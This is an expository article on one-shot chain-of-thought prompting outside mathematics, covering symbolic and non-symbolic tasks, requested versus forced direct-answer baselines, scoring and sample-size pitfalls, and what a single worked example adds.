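# One-shot chain-of-thought prompting outside mathematics and formal logic

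## One-shot chain of thought and what counts as symbolic structure

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, and an answer without them a direct answer. In the one-shot form, the prompt also contains one worked example, made up of a question, its reasoning, and its answer. The method took its present form in 2022. Its best-known successes are in arithmetic and formal logic, but people also use it for questions about common sense or cause and effect, and to explain why a molecule or a material behaves as it does. Those tasks have no agreed formal system, and it is much less clear that the written steps help with them.

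### How a prompt works

Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques, define a prompt as an input that guides a generative model's output. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the prompt it computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and starts again with the longer text. For a prompt x and an output of tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, the probability of the whole output is

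p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, stay the same whatever the prompt contains, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) points out. A prompt changes the model's behaviour only by changing the text the model predicts from.

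Chain of thought can help because each step the model writes becomes part of its input. Once the model has written "23 − 20 = 3", the 3 is part of the input for everything that follows, including the answer. A model that answers directly has only the prompt as input when it produces the first token of its answer. False steps also become input, so mistakes carry forward too. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, stress that a model writing out steps is still predicting one token after another, and that nothing in the procedure guarantees correct steps.

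The names for these kinds of prompt come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no example. A one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds several (typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments, as many as would fit). The paper treats one-shot as a separate category because it most resembles how people give each other some tasks. For example, people who hire workers online often show them one finished item. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent zero-shot, 68.0 percent one-shot and 71.2 percent few-shot, without any chain of thought.

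The word "learning" can be misleading about what a model gets from an example. Schulhoff and colleagues give a one-shot prompt that pairs "Night" with "Noche" and ends with "Morning" and a colon. No instruction mentions Spanish. The model learned Spanish during training, and the example only indicates which task to perform.

### One prompt in two versions

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced the method by putting reasoning into the examples. Earlier researchers had trained models to write out rationales, which required large and expensive collections of them. Wei and colleagues got a similar effect from a handful of examples in the prompt, with no training at all. Their opening illustration happens to be one-shot. In condensed wording, the two versions of the prompt, and what the model wrote in response to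 each, run as follows:

| | Direct-answer version | Chain-of-thought version |
|---|---|---|
| Example: question | Roger owns 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans with 3 balls in each. How many does that make? | The same |
| Example: reasoning | (none) | Roger starts with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. |
| Example: answer | The answer is 11. | The answer is 11. |
| New question | A cafeteria has 23 apples. The cooks use 20 for lunch and buy 6 more. How many apples are there now? | The same |
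| Model's output | The answer is 27. | 23 − 20 = 3 apples remain. 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) writes the one-shot direct-answer prompt as q₁ a₁ q, where q₁ and a₁ are the example's question and answer and q is the new question. The chain-of-thought prompt, q₁ y₁ q, replaces only a₁, using a reasoning trace y₁ that ends in the correct answer. Both prompts should include the example, because comparing a one-shot chain of thought with a zero-shot direct answer would mix the effect of the reasoning steps with the effect of having seen an example.

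The illustration shows one example, but the experiments were few-shot, with eight examples for most of the arithmetic tests. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM scored 17.9 percent with direct answers and 56.9 percent with chain of thought. Outside mathematics, results were mixed from the start. PaLM with chain of thought scored 75.6 percent on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several unstated facts, beating the previous best of 69.4 percent. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Wei and colleagues found almost no gain. When they put the reasoning after the answer on GSM8K, accuracy stayed at about the direct-answer level, as one would expect if the steps help by serving as input to the answer.

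A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. Their zero-shot prompt added "Let's think step by step" after the question. A second prompt gave the model's response back to it and asked for the answer in the required format. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K and from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on the easier word problems of MultiArith, but fell from 68.8 to 64.6 percent on CommonsenseQA.

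In the same experiments, accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 12.7 to 54.8 percent. But its questions are yes-or-no, so random guessing would score about 50 percent, and the much lower starting score suggests a problem with the format of the answers rather than the model's knowledge. When Kojima and colleagues used a plainer phrase to ask for the answer, the model scored 54.3 percent without reasoning and 52.3 percent with it. They concluded that their prompt did not improve commonsense reasoning.

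The two founding papers tested few-shot and zero-shot prompts rather than one-shot prompts, and later work has mostly done the same. Of the 20 datasets Sprague and colleagues used, only one, a collection of short mysteries and puzzles, had a prompt with exactly one example. Developers have since trained reasoning models to write at length before answering, which makes asking for steps unnecessary in many uses.

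### Symbolic, semi-symbolic and non-symbolic tasks

Sprague and colleagues found that chain of thought helps mainly in mathematics and formal logic, and they propose that these subjects differ from others because their tasks are symbolic. A task is symbolic if it has a natural formal system behind it that people agree on, such as arithmetic or first-order logic. For such a task, a function f turns the question q into an expression, S = f(q), and a solver evaluates the expression to give the answer, solve(S). If the question is "12 × 4", f barely changes it, and the solver is a calculator.

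Their example of a non-symbolic task comes from CommonsenseQA and asks where on a river a person could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day (presumably at a waterfall). A logician could formalise the question with predicates for cups, rivers and falling water, and a physicist could build a simulation, but these would be different systems and neither would be the standard one. The question therefore doesn't count as symbolic, because the definition requires a formal system that people agree on.

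That leaves a good deal to judgement, since "natural" and "agreed" both come in degrees. Sprague and colleagues accept this and treat the distinction as a spectrum, with semi-symbolic tasks in the middle. Their main example is the murder mysteries of MuSR, a dataset that Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *MuSR*, built to combine common sense with several steps of inference. Each mystery has two suspects and obeys one rule:

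motive(X) ∧ means(X) ∧ opportunity(X) ⟹ murderer(X)

The murderer is whoever had a motive, the means and the opportunity. A program chooses the murderer and assigns that suspect all three facts. The innocent suspect gets two of the three, plus a suspicious fact that proves nothing, such as a link to a gang. GPT-4 then expands each fact into supporting details and writes a story of up to about 1,000 words around them. A filter keeps words such as "motive" out of those details, so the reader has to infer the motive from what people did.

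The solver only has to check three conditions for two people here. All the difficulty is in f, which has to supply facts that the story never states. *ABACUS* (2026) gives an example of this going wrong in a MuSR case. Someone has poisoned Murray with bleach, and both suspects, Gloria and Chris, had access to it. Murray had leaked Gloria's choreography to a rival troupe. The only other evidence against Chris, a coach, is a three-year-old report that a player accidentally swallowed cleaning fluid. The benchmark's answer is Gloria, but the language model Kimi chose Chris after inferring a possible blackmail motive from the old report, which the story does not support.

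The mistake came from Kimi's judgment of what counts as a motive, not from the rule, so no theorem prover would have caught it. The rule requires each condition to be true or false, but the story supports each one only to a degree. The method in *ABACUS* instead scores each condition between 0 and 1. It gave Gloria 0.90 for motive and Chris 0.23, while their scores for means and opportunity were much closer.

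### An arithmetic question and a materials question

The function f turns the cafeteria problem in the table above into S = 23 − 20 + 6, which any calculator evaluates to 9. Two people who disagree about the answer can settle the matter without reading each other's explanations.

The other question is why a metal usually becomes stronger when its grains, the small crystals that make it up, become smaller. The textbook answer describes a mechanism: a metal bends permanently when defects called dislocations slide through its crystals, and smaller grains mean more grain boundaries to obstruct the sliding.

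Answering this question means explaining why a metal gets stronger as its grains shrink. The Hall–Petch relation describes this pattern but doesn't explain it. It gives the metal's strength as σ = σ₀ + k/√d, where d is the average grain diameter and σ₀ and k are constants measured for each metal. Given the constants, "how strong will this steel be with grains of 10 micrometres?" is as symbolic as the apple problem. *Seeing Beyond Words* (2025), which presents a benchmark for materials science, similarly separates tasks about how much grain size affects strength from tasks that trace causes from processing through structure to properties.

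Without a solver, a test needs a reference answer and a grader. *MSQA* (Cheung, Shen and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,757 long-answer questions in materials science, 818 of them about the relation between structure and properties. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference using a written rubric, and it agreed with human experts about 77 percent of the time. Phi-4-mini never scored above 52 percent with GPT-4o as the grader, but it scored 92 percent when the smaller GPT-4o-mini graded instead. The smaller model favored long answers and accepted vague ones. The cafeteria problem avoids this dependence on the grader because any working calculator can confirm that the answer is 9.

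A task may not even have a single right answer to compare a response with. *MATRIX* (McGrath, Chong and colleagues, 2026) also grades long explanations in materials science by rubric, and when it asks a model to propose a hypothesis, it accepts any response that is scientifically plausible and fits the context.

### The prompt, the model and the reasoning

Does one-shot chain of thought raise accuracy on questions like the one about grains, which have no agreed solver? The gain is accuracy with chain of thought minus accuracy with a direct answer, in percentage points, and the prompt helps if the gain is positive. A positive gain doesn't show that the model can do the task or that the reasoning it wrote is sound, though readers of the literature often assume both.

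A model's failure with one prompt does not show that it cannot do the task. Wei and colleagues describe standard prompting as giving only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and the MultiArith results support this. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised text-davinci-002's score from 17.7 percent with direct answers to 78.7 percent, with no change to the model's parameters. The same caution applies equally when chain-of-thought prompting fails. A model that gets nearly every question right with or without chain of thought would also show no gain.

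A model can reach a correct answer through unsound reasoning, or a wrong answer through sound reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 few-shot chains of thought that led to correct answers on GSM8K and found that two had done so by coincidence. Kojima and colleagues report the opposite case, in which a zero-shot prompt asked for the most likely place to find a well-used toy car. The model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it answered "house". The benchmark's answer was "child's room". *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) also separates accuracy from reasoning quality, in materials science and biology. Automatic scores showed that the answers of a model called SciReasoner were accurate, but could not show that its reasoning traces were useful to experts.

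The gain from chain of thought is harder to measure when the question is why smaller grains make a metal stronger, because the explanation is the answer. Sprague and colleagues note that free-form responses blur the line between a chain of thought and a direct answer, and a direct answer to a "why" question seems to be just a shorter explanation. The gain is easy to measure if the question has a fixed set of answers, as in the yes-or-no version that Cheung and colleagues wrote of their test. But a model can answer "yes" to the claim that smaller grains make a metal stronger without being able to explain why.

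## How the gain from chain of thought is measured

The gain from chain of thought is a model's accuracy with chain of thought minus its accuracy with direct answers. A gain of 3 points can mean either that written steps hardly matter for the task, or that the model's direct-answer accuracy was already high because it wrote out steps in those answers too.

Evaluators usually ask for a direct answer without enforcing it. Wei and colleagues showed the model examples that contained only answers, and Sprague and colleagues told models to answer immediately, but in both cases the model could still write other text first. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined with a direct-answer baseline did not prevent the model from reasoning before it answered.

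### Requested and forced answers

There are two main ways to obtain D. In the requested baseline, the evaluator just asks the model to answer without any reasoning. In the forced baseline, the evaluator starts the model's reply with the first part of an answer and cuts the model off after a few more words, so it has no room to reason.

One example comes from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The task is to find the number by which to multiply 10 in order to divide it by 2/3, and the correct answer is 3/2. When told to give only the final answer, without any working, a Qwen model first explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and reached 3/2 in 84 tokens. When the evaluators began the answer for it, the model wrote "10 × 3/2", which is wrong because it is the result of the division rather than the multiplier. With chain of thought, it reached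 3/2 in 218 tokens. On this question, chain of thought therefore shows a gain only when compared with the answer that the evaluators began.

To see how common this is, Ariel and colleagues tested 29 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with up to 35 billion parameters. They repeated the experiment on six more, four of them with at least 70 billion parameters, and on Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, with its built-in reasoning switched off. The main comparison was zero-shot, used "Let's think step by step" as the chain-of-thought instruction, and averaged results over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates. Besides MATH-500, the models answered the school word problems of GSM8K, the logic and language tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The forced baseline allowed 16 tokens after the opening,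 or 64 on HotpotQA, where some answers are long names.

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens, and write w for the share of a model's requested answers that are long. On average, w was 43 percent on both GSM8K and MATH-500, and 32 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it ranged from 0 to 100 percent across models.

A long answer doesn't necessarily contain reasoning. A language model judged a sample of 2,525 requested answers and found a reasoning step in at most 1 percent of the short ones. It found one in 63 percent of the long answers on GSM8K, 68 percent on MATH-500 and 44 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. That makes w an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

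The wording of the request makes a big difference to w. On GSM8K, average w was 100 percent when the prompt didn't mention working, and 33 percent when it forbade showing any working "under any circumstances". Five answer-only examples in the prompt also nearly stopped the long answers. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8 and 25.1 percent under all six requests the researchers tried.

Since some models reason in the requested baseline far more than others, the choice of baseline affects which models seem to benefit. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models under both baselines to see which one gained more from chain of thought. Switching baselines reversed the result for 20 percent of pairs on GSM8K, 21 percent on MATH-500 and 18 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, while changing only the prompt template reversed 4 to 8 percent. Among the six further models, switching baselines reversed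 9 of 45 comparisons.

Some published conclusions also depend on the baseline. Kojima and colleagues reported that larger models gain more from chain of thought. On MATH-500, this held in seven of eight model series under the requested baseline but only four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series under the requested baseline and all eight under the forced one.

Mismatched baselines can also lead a team to use chain of thought on the wrong models. Ariel and colleagues imagined a team that can use chain of thought for only a third of its models and asks the others for the answer alone. On MATH-500, choosing that third by forced gains rather than requested gains lost 13.1 points per chosen model. A team that doesn't yet know how it will run its models can split its trial questions between the two baselines, which reduced the worst-case loss on all four benchmarks.

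### A correction for long answers

Let R be accuracy in the requested baseline and F accuracy in the forced one. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then R is a weighted average,

R = w × C + (1 − w) × F,

and subtracting both sides from C gives

C − R = (1 − w) × (C − F).

The requested gain is the forced gain multiplied by 1 − w. On the 398 MATH-500 questions with numeric answers, 79 percent of Qwen4-Max's requested answers were long (w = 0.79), and chain of thought gained 16.0 points over the forced baseline. The formula predicts a requested gain of 16.0 × (1 − 0.79) ≈ 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 3.9. This gain understates how much written steps help the model in competition mathematics, because the model was already writing at length in most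 of its "direct" answers.

The same model also answered 100 questions from each benchmark under all three conditions:

| Qwen4-Max, zero-shot | Correct with chain of thought (%) | Correct when forced (%) | Correct when requested (%) | w (%) | Forced gain (points) | Forced gain × (1 − w) | Requested gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.3 | 90.2 | 94.9 | 76 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
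| MATH-500 | 98.9 | 83.9 | 95.5 | 76 | 15.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 92.0 | 75.9 | 84.0 | 39 | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| HotpotQA | 66.0 | 63.9 | 63.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

*Gains come from unrounded accuracies. On HotpotQA, w counts answers longer than 64 tokens.*

The two assumptions behind the formula are only roughly true. Across the 29 models on MATH-500, long requested answers were right 38.0 percent of the time, compared with 46.9 percent for chain-of-thought answers to the same questions and 17.7 percent for forced answers. The correction still removed most of the disagreement there. Forced gains put 84 of the 406 pairs of models in a different order from requested gains, and corrected gains only 24. On GSM8K, the number of pairs ordered differently fell from 83 to 48.

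The correction failed on HotpotQA because length is a poor sign of reasoning when a correct answer may be a long name. Only 20 percent of the answers longer than 16 tokens contained a reasoning step, and raising the cutoff to 64 tokens missed 87 percent of the answers that contained reasoning. Chain of thought also added little on this benchmark, with a median gain of 1.6 points over the requested baseline and 0.7 over the forced one. Switching between the baselines still reversed the order of 21 percent of model pairs, because small differences can reorder models whose gains are all close to zero.

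### Which reports of no gain could be hidden gains

A study may find no gain from chain of thought on a non-symbolic task even though reasoning helps, if the model also reasoned in its direct answers. On HotpotQA, the least symbolic of the four benchmarks, the typical model did almost as well when forced to answer without written reasoning as it did with chain of thought, so reasoning in the direct answers does not explain the small gain there.

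Many of the results from Sprague and colleagues probably hold too, although their baseline relied on asking the model to answer directly. They recorded where the answer began in each zero-shot direct response. For the five commonsense datasets, the average position was between the 4th and the 46th character, depending on the model and dataset. Forty-six characters is about eight words, enough for a stock opening but hardly for an argument. A few responses may have been long, but averages this low show that the models did not usually reason before answering.

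How often a model reasons explicitly also seems to depend on the format of the question. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) switched off the reasoning mode of six models, or set it to its minimum, and checked zero-shot responses for explicit inference. It appeared in about 5 percent of responses to yes-or-no questions, 46 percent of responses to multiple-choice questions and nearly 100 percent of responses to open-ended ones. The open-ended questions were all mathematical, so the effects of subject and format are hard to separate in those figures. But when the researchers took one set of multiple-choice questions that had numerical answers and rewrote them as yes-or-no and open-ended questions, Qwen3-32B reasoned in 37 percent of its responses to the yes-or-no versions, 87 percent for multiple choice and 90 percent for the open-ended versions.

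Hidden gains are therefore unlikely on yes-or-no tests and more likely where a model has to compose its answer, such as an explanation of why small grains strengthen a metal. On multiple-choice tests, the likelihood depends on the model. Lei and colleagues found explicit inference in 4 percent of Qwen3-32B's responses to humanities questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, and in 83 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. If a paper reports no gain for a model like DeepSeek-V4-Flash and gives neither w nor the text of the direct answers, readers can't tell whether chain of thought failed to help or had already helped in the baseline.

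A large forced gain is not enough to show a hidden gain, because starting a model's reply can itself lower accuracy. When Lei and colleagues told four models to answer yes-or-no questions without any reasoning, the models almost never reasoned visibly. Starting the reply for them still lowered accuracy by another 9 points, which the removal of written reasoning can't explain. Part of the drop occurred because models sometimes left the answer box empty or unclosed. Ariel and colleagues saw something similar in DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on HotpotQA. With chain of thought, it gained 8.4 points over its forced answers but only 0.8 over its requested ones, and most of the difference came from short requested answers. By contrast, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored higher on MATH-500 when the evaluators began its answer (50.7 percent) than when they only asked for one (36.2 percent). The best evidence of a hidden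 gain is a large forced gain together with requested answers that visibly contain reasoning.

The requested baseline suits someone deciding whether to add "think step by step" to a prompt that would otherwise ask for the answer alone. An evaluator who wants to know whether written steps improve accuracy at all needs direct answers produced without any written steps. These can be hard to get because users can no longer switch off reasoning in the current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

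The broad contrast between symbolic and other tasks does not depend on the baseline. On BIG-Bench Hard, Ariel and colleagues found that the gain from chain of thought was larger on algorithmic tasks than on language tasks, by 14.5 points under the requested baseline and 18.2 points under the forced one.

### Extraction, score limits and cost

Even with a sound baseline, the scoring program can create or hide a gain. Ariel and colleagues first used strict scoring, which accepted an answer only inside a box. On HotpotQA, Qwen3.5-122B usually left out the box when asked to answer directly, so it scored 18.8 percent directly and 61.6 percent with chain of thought, an apparent gain of 42.8 points. When the scoring also accepted correct answers outside the box, the model scored 61.3 percent directly and 64.2 percent with chain of thought, a gain of 2.9 points.

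The error can also make chain of thought look worse, since an answer at the end of a long response is harder for a program to find. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, Sprague and colleagues measured 89.8 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash with zero-shot direct answers and 84.6 percent with chain of thought. Their program failed to find an answer in 4.6 percent of the chain-of-thought responses and 0.1 percent of the direct ones. If those responses counted as wrong, they could account for up to 4.5 points of the 5.2-point loss.

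The gain from chain of thought cannot exceed 100 minus the direct score, so a high direct score leaves little room for improvement. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, GPT-4o scored 98.1 percent directly and 98.9 percent with zero-shot chain of thought. That gain of 0.8 points would mean that chain of thought removed about two fifths of the remaining errors, though it is far smaller than the model's 37-point gain on GSM8K. Comparing scores near the level of guessing also provides very little evidence about reasoning. On GPQA, which has difficult science questions with four options each, GPT-4o scored 25.9 percent directly and 23.7 percent with chain of thought.

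Chain of thought also uses more computing. In the example about dividing by 2/3, it took 218 tokens, while the forced answer took 12. With the same number of tokens, an evaluator could collect about 18 direct answers to differently worded prompts and keep the most common one. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would match the two methods' computing in this way or a similar one. Otherwise, a gain of about a point might only reflect the extra computing.

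A limit on output length can lower the score of the method that produces longer outputs. Ariel and colleagues switched on the built-in reasoning of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and allowed it up to 30,720 tokens per question. The model scored 55.3 percent on GSM8K this way, compared with 96.3 percent with prompted chain of thought, but 42 percent of its outputs with built-in reasoning hit the limit and were counted as wrong.

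### How many questions a test needs

Small gains are easy to miss in a small test. Because the model answers the same questions with and without chain of thought, an evaluator can compare the results question by question. Let b be the share of questions that the model gets right only with chain of thought, and c the share it gets right only with a direct answer. The gain is δ = b − c, and the disagreement rate is d = b + c. If d is 20 percent and δ is 2 percentage points, then b is 11 percent and c is 9 percent. In a test of 1,000 questions, the model would get 110 right only with chain of thought and 90 right only with a direct answer.

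Questions on which the two conditions agree contribute nothing to the gain. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for paired results of this kind, uses only the questions on which they disagree. If the conditions disagree on a fraction d of n questions, the standard error of the gain (its typical random error) is approximately √(d/n) when the gain is small. For 1,000 questions and d = 0.20, that is 1.4 percentage points. A measured gain of 2 points would then have a 95 percent interval from about −0.8 to +4.8, which includes zero.

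To plan a test, an evaluator usually accepts a 5 percent risk of declaring a difference that doesn't exist and asks for an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so the true gain has to equal their sum:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d/n), which gives n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d/δ².

With d = 0.20 and δ = 0.02, n ≈ 7.84 × 0.20/0.0004 = 3,920, so a test needs about 3,900 questions to reliably detect a true gain of 2 points. A gain of 5 points needs only about 630, while a gain of 1 point needs nearly 16,000. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluations, likewise warns that a 2-point gap between models on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

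Ignoring the pairing makes the test much less sensitive. For a model that is right about 75 percent of the time, using separate sets of questions would require about 7,350 questions for each condition. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, in 40 real comparisons between models, the unpaired calculation typically required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

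The formula assumes that the questions are independent. In DROP, a reading test, many questions share a passage, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for this made the standard error about three times as large. Randomness in the model's answers also adds noise, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Sampling several answers to each question and averaging their scores reduces it. In an example by Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the total variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of it.

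Testing many models and datasets at once requires even stronger evidence for each gain. Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models on 13 datasets outside mathematics and formal logic. To avoid false positives across the 182 comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.00027 instead of the usual 0.05. With that threshold and the same disagreement rate, a test would need more than 9,000 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point gain. Gains that meet the stricter threshold are more credible, but some real gains may not meet it.

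"No detected gain" is therefore a weaker claim than "no gain". To support the stronger claim, an evaluator can set a limit in advance, below which a gain is too small to matter, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests of this kind. Suppose the limit is 2 points, the measured gain is exactly zero and d is 20 percent. With 1,000 questions, the 95 percent interval runs from −2.8 to +2.8 points, so a gain that matters is still possible. With 3,920 questions, it runs from −1.4 to +1.4, and the evaluator can reasonably say that any average gain is too small to matter for that model, prompt and kind of question.

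Even when the gain is zero, chain of thought may have changed many individual answers. With a disagreement rate of 20 percent, for example, it corrects 10 percent of the answers and changes another 10 percent from right to wrong.

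## What one worked example adds to a prompt

A model can write a chain of thought without a worked example, so the effect of the example can be measured separately from the effect of the steps. The example's contribution is one-shot chain-of-thought accuracy minus zero-shot chain-of-thought accuracy.

An example can supply an answer format, a kind of step to write, a procedure to copy, and facts about the domain. The tennis-ball problem and the question about metal grains differ mainly in the last two:

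| What the example supplies | Tennis-ball example | Grain-size example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | A number after "The answer is" | A sentence or two naming the cause |
| Kind of step | A short statement with one calculation | A short statement linking a cause to an effect |
| Procedure | Turn each event into an operation and keep a running total | Go from the structure, through a process, to the property |
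| Facts | None that another problem needs | Grain boundaries obstruct dislocations |

The arithmetic procedure carries over to the cafeteria's apples because the new question contains every number the model needs. Now suppose the example explains why small grains strengthen a metal, and the new question asks why glass is transparent. The textbook answer is that visible light doesn't carry enough energy to excite the electrons in glass, so it passes through. The model can still follow the example's outline, but the outline doesn't help it find this process. The fact about grains doesn't help either, since glass has none, so the model has to know about electrons and light from its training.

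An example about grains would help more if the new question were why tiny hard particles strengthen an aluminium alloy, because the particles, like grain boundaries, obstruct dislocations. But the example would then contain part of the answer.

### Format, and how much to write

Examples can raise a model's score greatly just by showing it the expected answer format. Jin and Lu (2023), in *Tab-CoT*, gave OpenAI's code-davinci-002 the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA and took the first "yes" or "no" in each response as the answer. With zero-shot direct answers, the model scored 3.3 percent, far below chance, so most responses evidently contained no usable answer. Six examples with answers but no reasoning raised the score to 67.1 percent. Six examples can't supply the facts behind 2,290 varied questions, so most of the increase must have come from getting the model to answer in the expected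 form.

Kojima and colleagues found a similar effect when they put worked examples from CommonsenseQA before arithmetic questions. The examples helped substantially on an arithmetic test that was also multiple-choice, and much less on MultiArith, where the answers are numbers. On both tests, this few-shot prompt did worse than "Let's think step by step" with no examples.

The scoring method therefore affects how useful examples appear. When Ariel and colleagues put five answer-only examples before BIG-Bench Hard questions and asked for the answer alone, average accuracy rose by 21.7 points under strict scoring, but by only 1.4 points when the scoring also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. The models had mostly learned from the examples to use the answer box, which raised the share of responses in the required format from 56 to 99 percent.

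Examples also show a model how much to write. On GSM8K, adding five answer-only examples to the requested baseline cut the share of long answers from 43.7 to 4.0 percent and lowered accuracy by 5.67 points. In the forced baseline, where answers already had no written reasoning, adding five such examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points.

This matters for one-shot comparisons, in which the direct-answer prompt contains an answer-only example. If one such example also discourages written reasoning, chain of thought could show a larger gain one-shot than zero-shot only because the direct answers got worse. Ariel and colleagues tested five examples rather than one, so the size of the effect with one example is unknown.

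### Examples with faulty reasoning

If a model learns how to reason from the examples, examples with bad reasoning should make its performance much worse. Two studies from 2022 tested this with few-shot prompts and models that are now long out of date.

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the reasoning in every example by hand so that it no longer justified the answer. One example asks how many chocolates remain if Leah had 32, her sister had 42, and they ate 35. The valid reasoning adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42 to find that the sister had 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

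The researchers tested text-davinci-002 on 800 questions from GSM8K and on Bamboogle, which has 125 questions that each combine several facts. They scored Bamboogle by F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

| Examples in the prompt (few-shot) | GSM8K (% correct) | Bamboogle (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5 | 45.2 |
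| Invalid reasoning about the right things | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Reasoning in scrambled order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Reasoning about something else | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Wang and colleagues stress that invalid examples kept more than 80 percent of the accuracy that valid ones produced. By a stricter measure, invalid examples preserved 73 percent of the gain from valid ones on GSM8K and 76 percent on Bamboogle. When the model reached a correct answer after seeing invalid examples, its own reasoning was almost always sound, so it wasn't copying their logic. Examples with reasoning about the wrong people and quantities did far more harm, and on GSM8K they were worse than giving no reasoning at all.

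The factual questions are more interesting here because their answers depend on knowledge rather than calculation. In one Bamboogle example, the task is to name the grandchild of Dambar Shah, a historical king. The valid reasoning gives the name of his son and then of his son's child. These names don't help with any other question, but the example shows that the model should first find an intermediate person or thing.

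Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, found that faulty examples did much more harm on one task than on another. They tested a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, wrong equations such as "5 + 3 = 7" in the examples lowered accuracy only from 27.4 to 24.4 percent, compared with 10.1 percent for direct answers. The harm was greater when the model had to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line." The worked example for that sentence notes that Murray plays basketball and that being perfect from the line is part of basketball. Examples like this raised accuracy from 71.1 percent for direct answers to 93.7 percent, but with examples that assigned the activities to the wrong sports, accuracy was 46.0 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

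A worked example with a wrong sum still shows the model what kind of step to write, and the model can do the next sum correctly. In the sports task, the answer depends on whether the two sports match. An example that names two different sports and then answers "yes" contradicts the procedure it should demonstrate. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh likewise suggest that the model failed to connect the statement about the player with the statement about the activity.

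Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by 22.6 points on judging whether sentences about sport are plausible, which no agreed formal system decides. This is probably because one procedure fits every question: name the player's sport, name the activity's sport, and compare them. Accuracy was still 92.1 percent when the researchers replaced each activity in the examples with the word "ACTIVITY", so the facts in the examples hardly mattered, and the model was supplying the facts it needed from its training. Explanations of mechanisms rarely follow a shared procedure this specific.

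### A procedure to copy

Jin and Lu also compared a zero-shot prompt with a version that adds one worked example, using two tasks. The zero-shot prompt supplies a table's column headings (step, subquestion, process and result), and the model reasons by filling in the table. In one task, the model tracks whether a coin is heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone. In the other, it joins the last letters of four words.

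| Prompt | Coin flips (% correct) | Last letters (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, general headings | 85.0 | 25.2 |
| Zero-shot, headings written for the task | 96.2 | 72.8 |
| One-shot, general headings | 100.0 | 96.0 |

The model wrote out its steps in all three conditions, so these increases measure what the example added to a chain of thought, not the gain over direct answers. The example added a lot on the last-letter task. It has one row per word, each row attaches that word's last letter to the answer so far, and the same procedure solves every question in the test.

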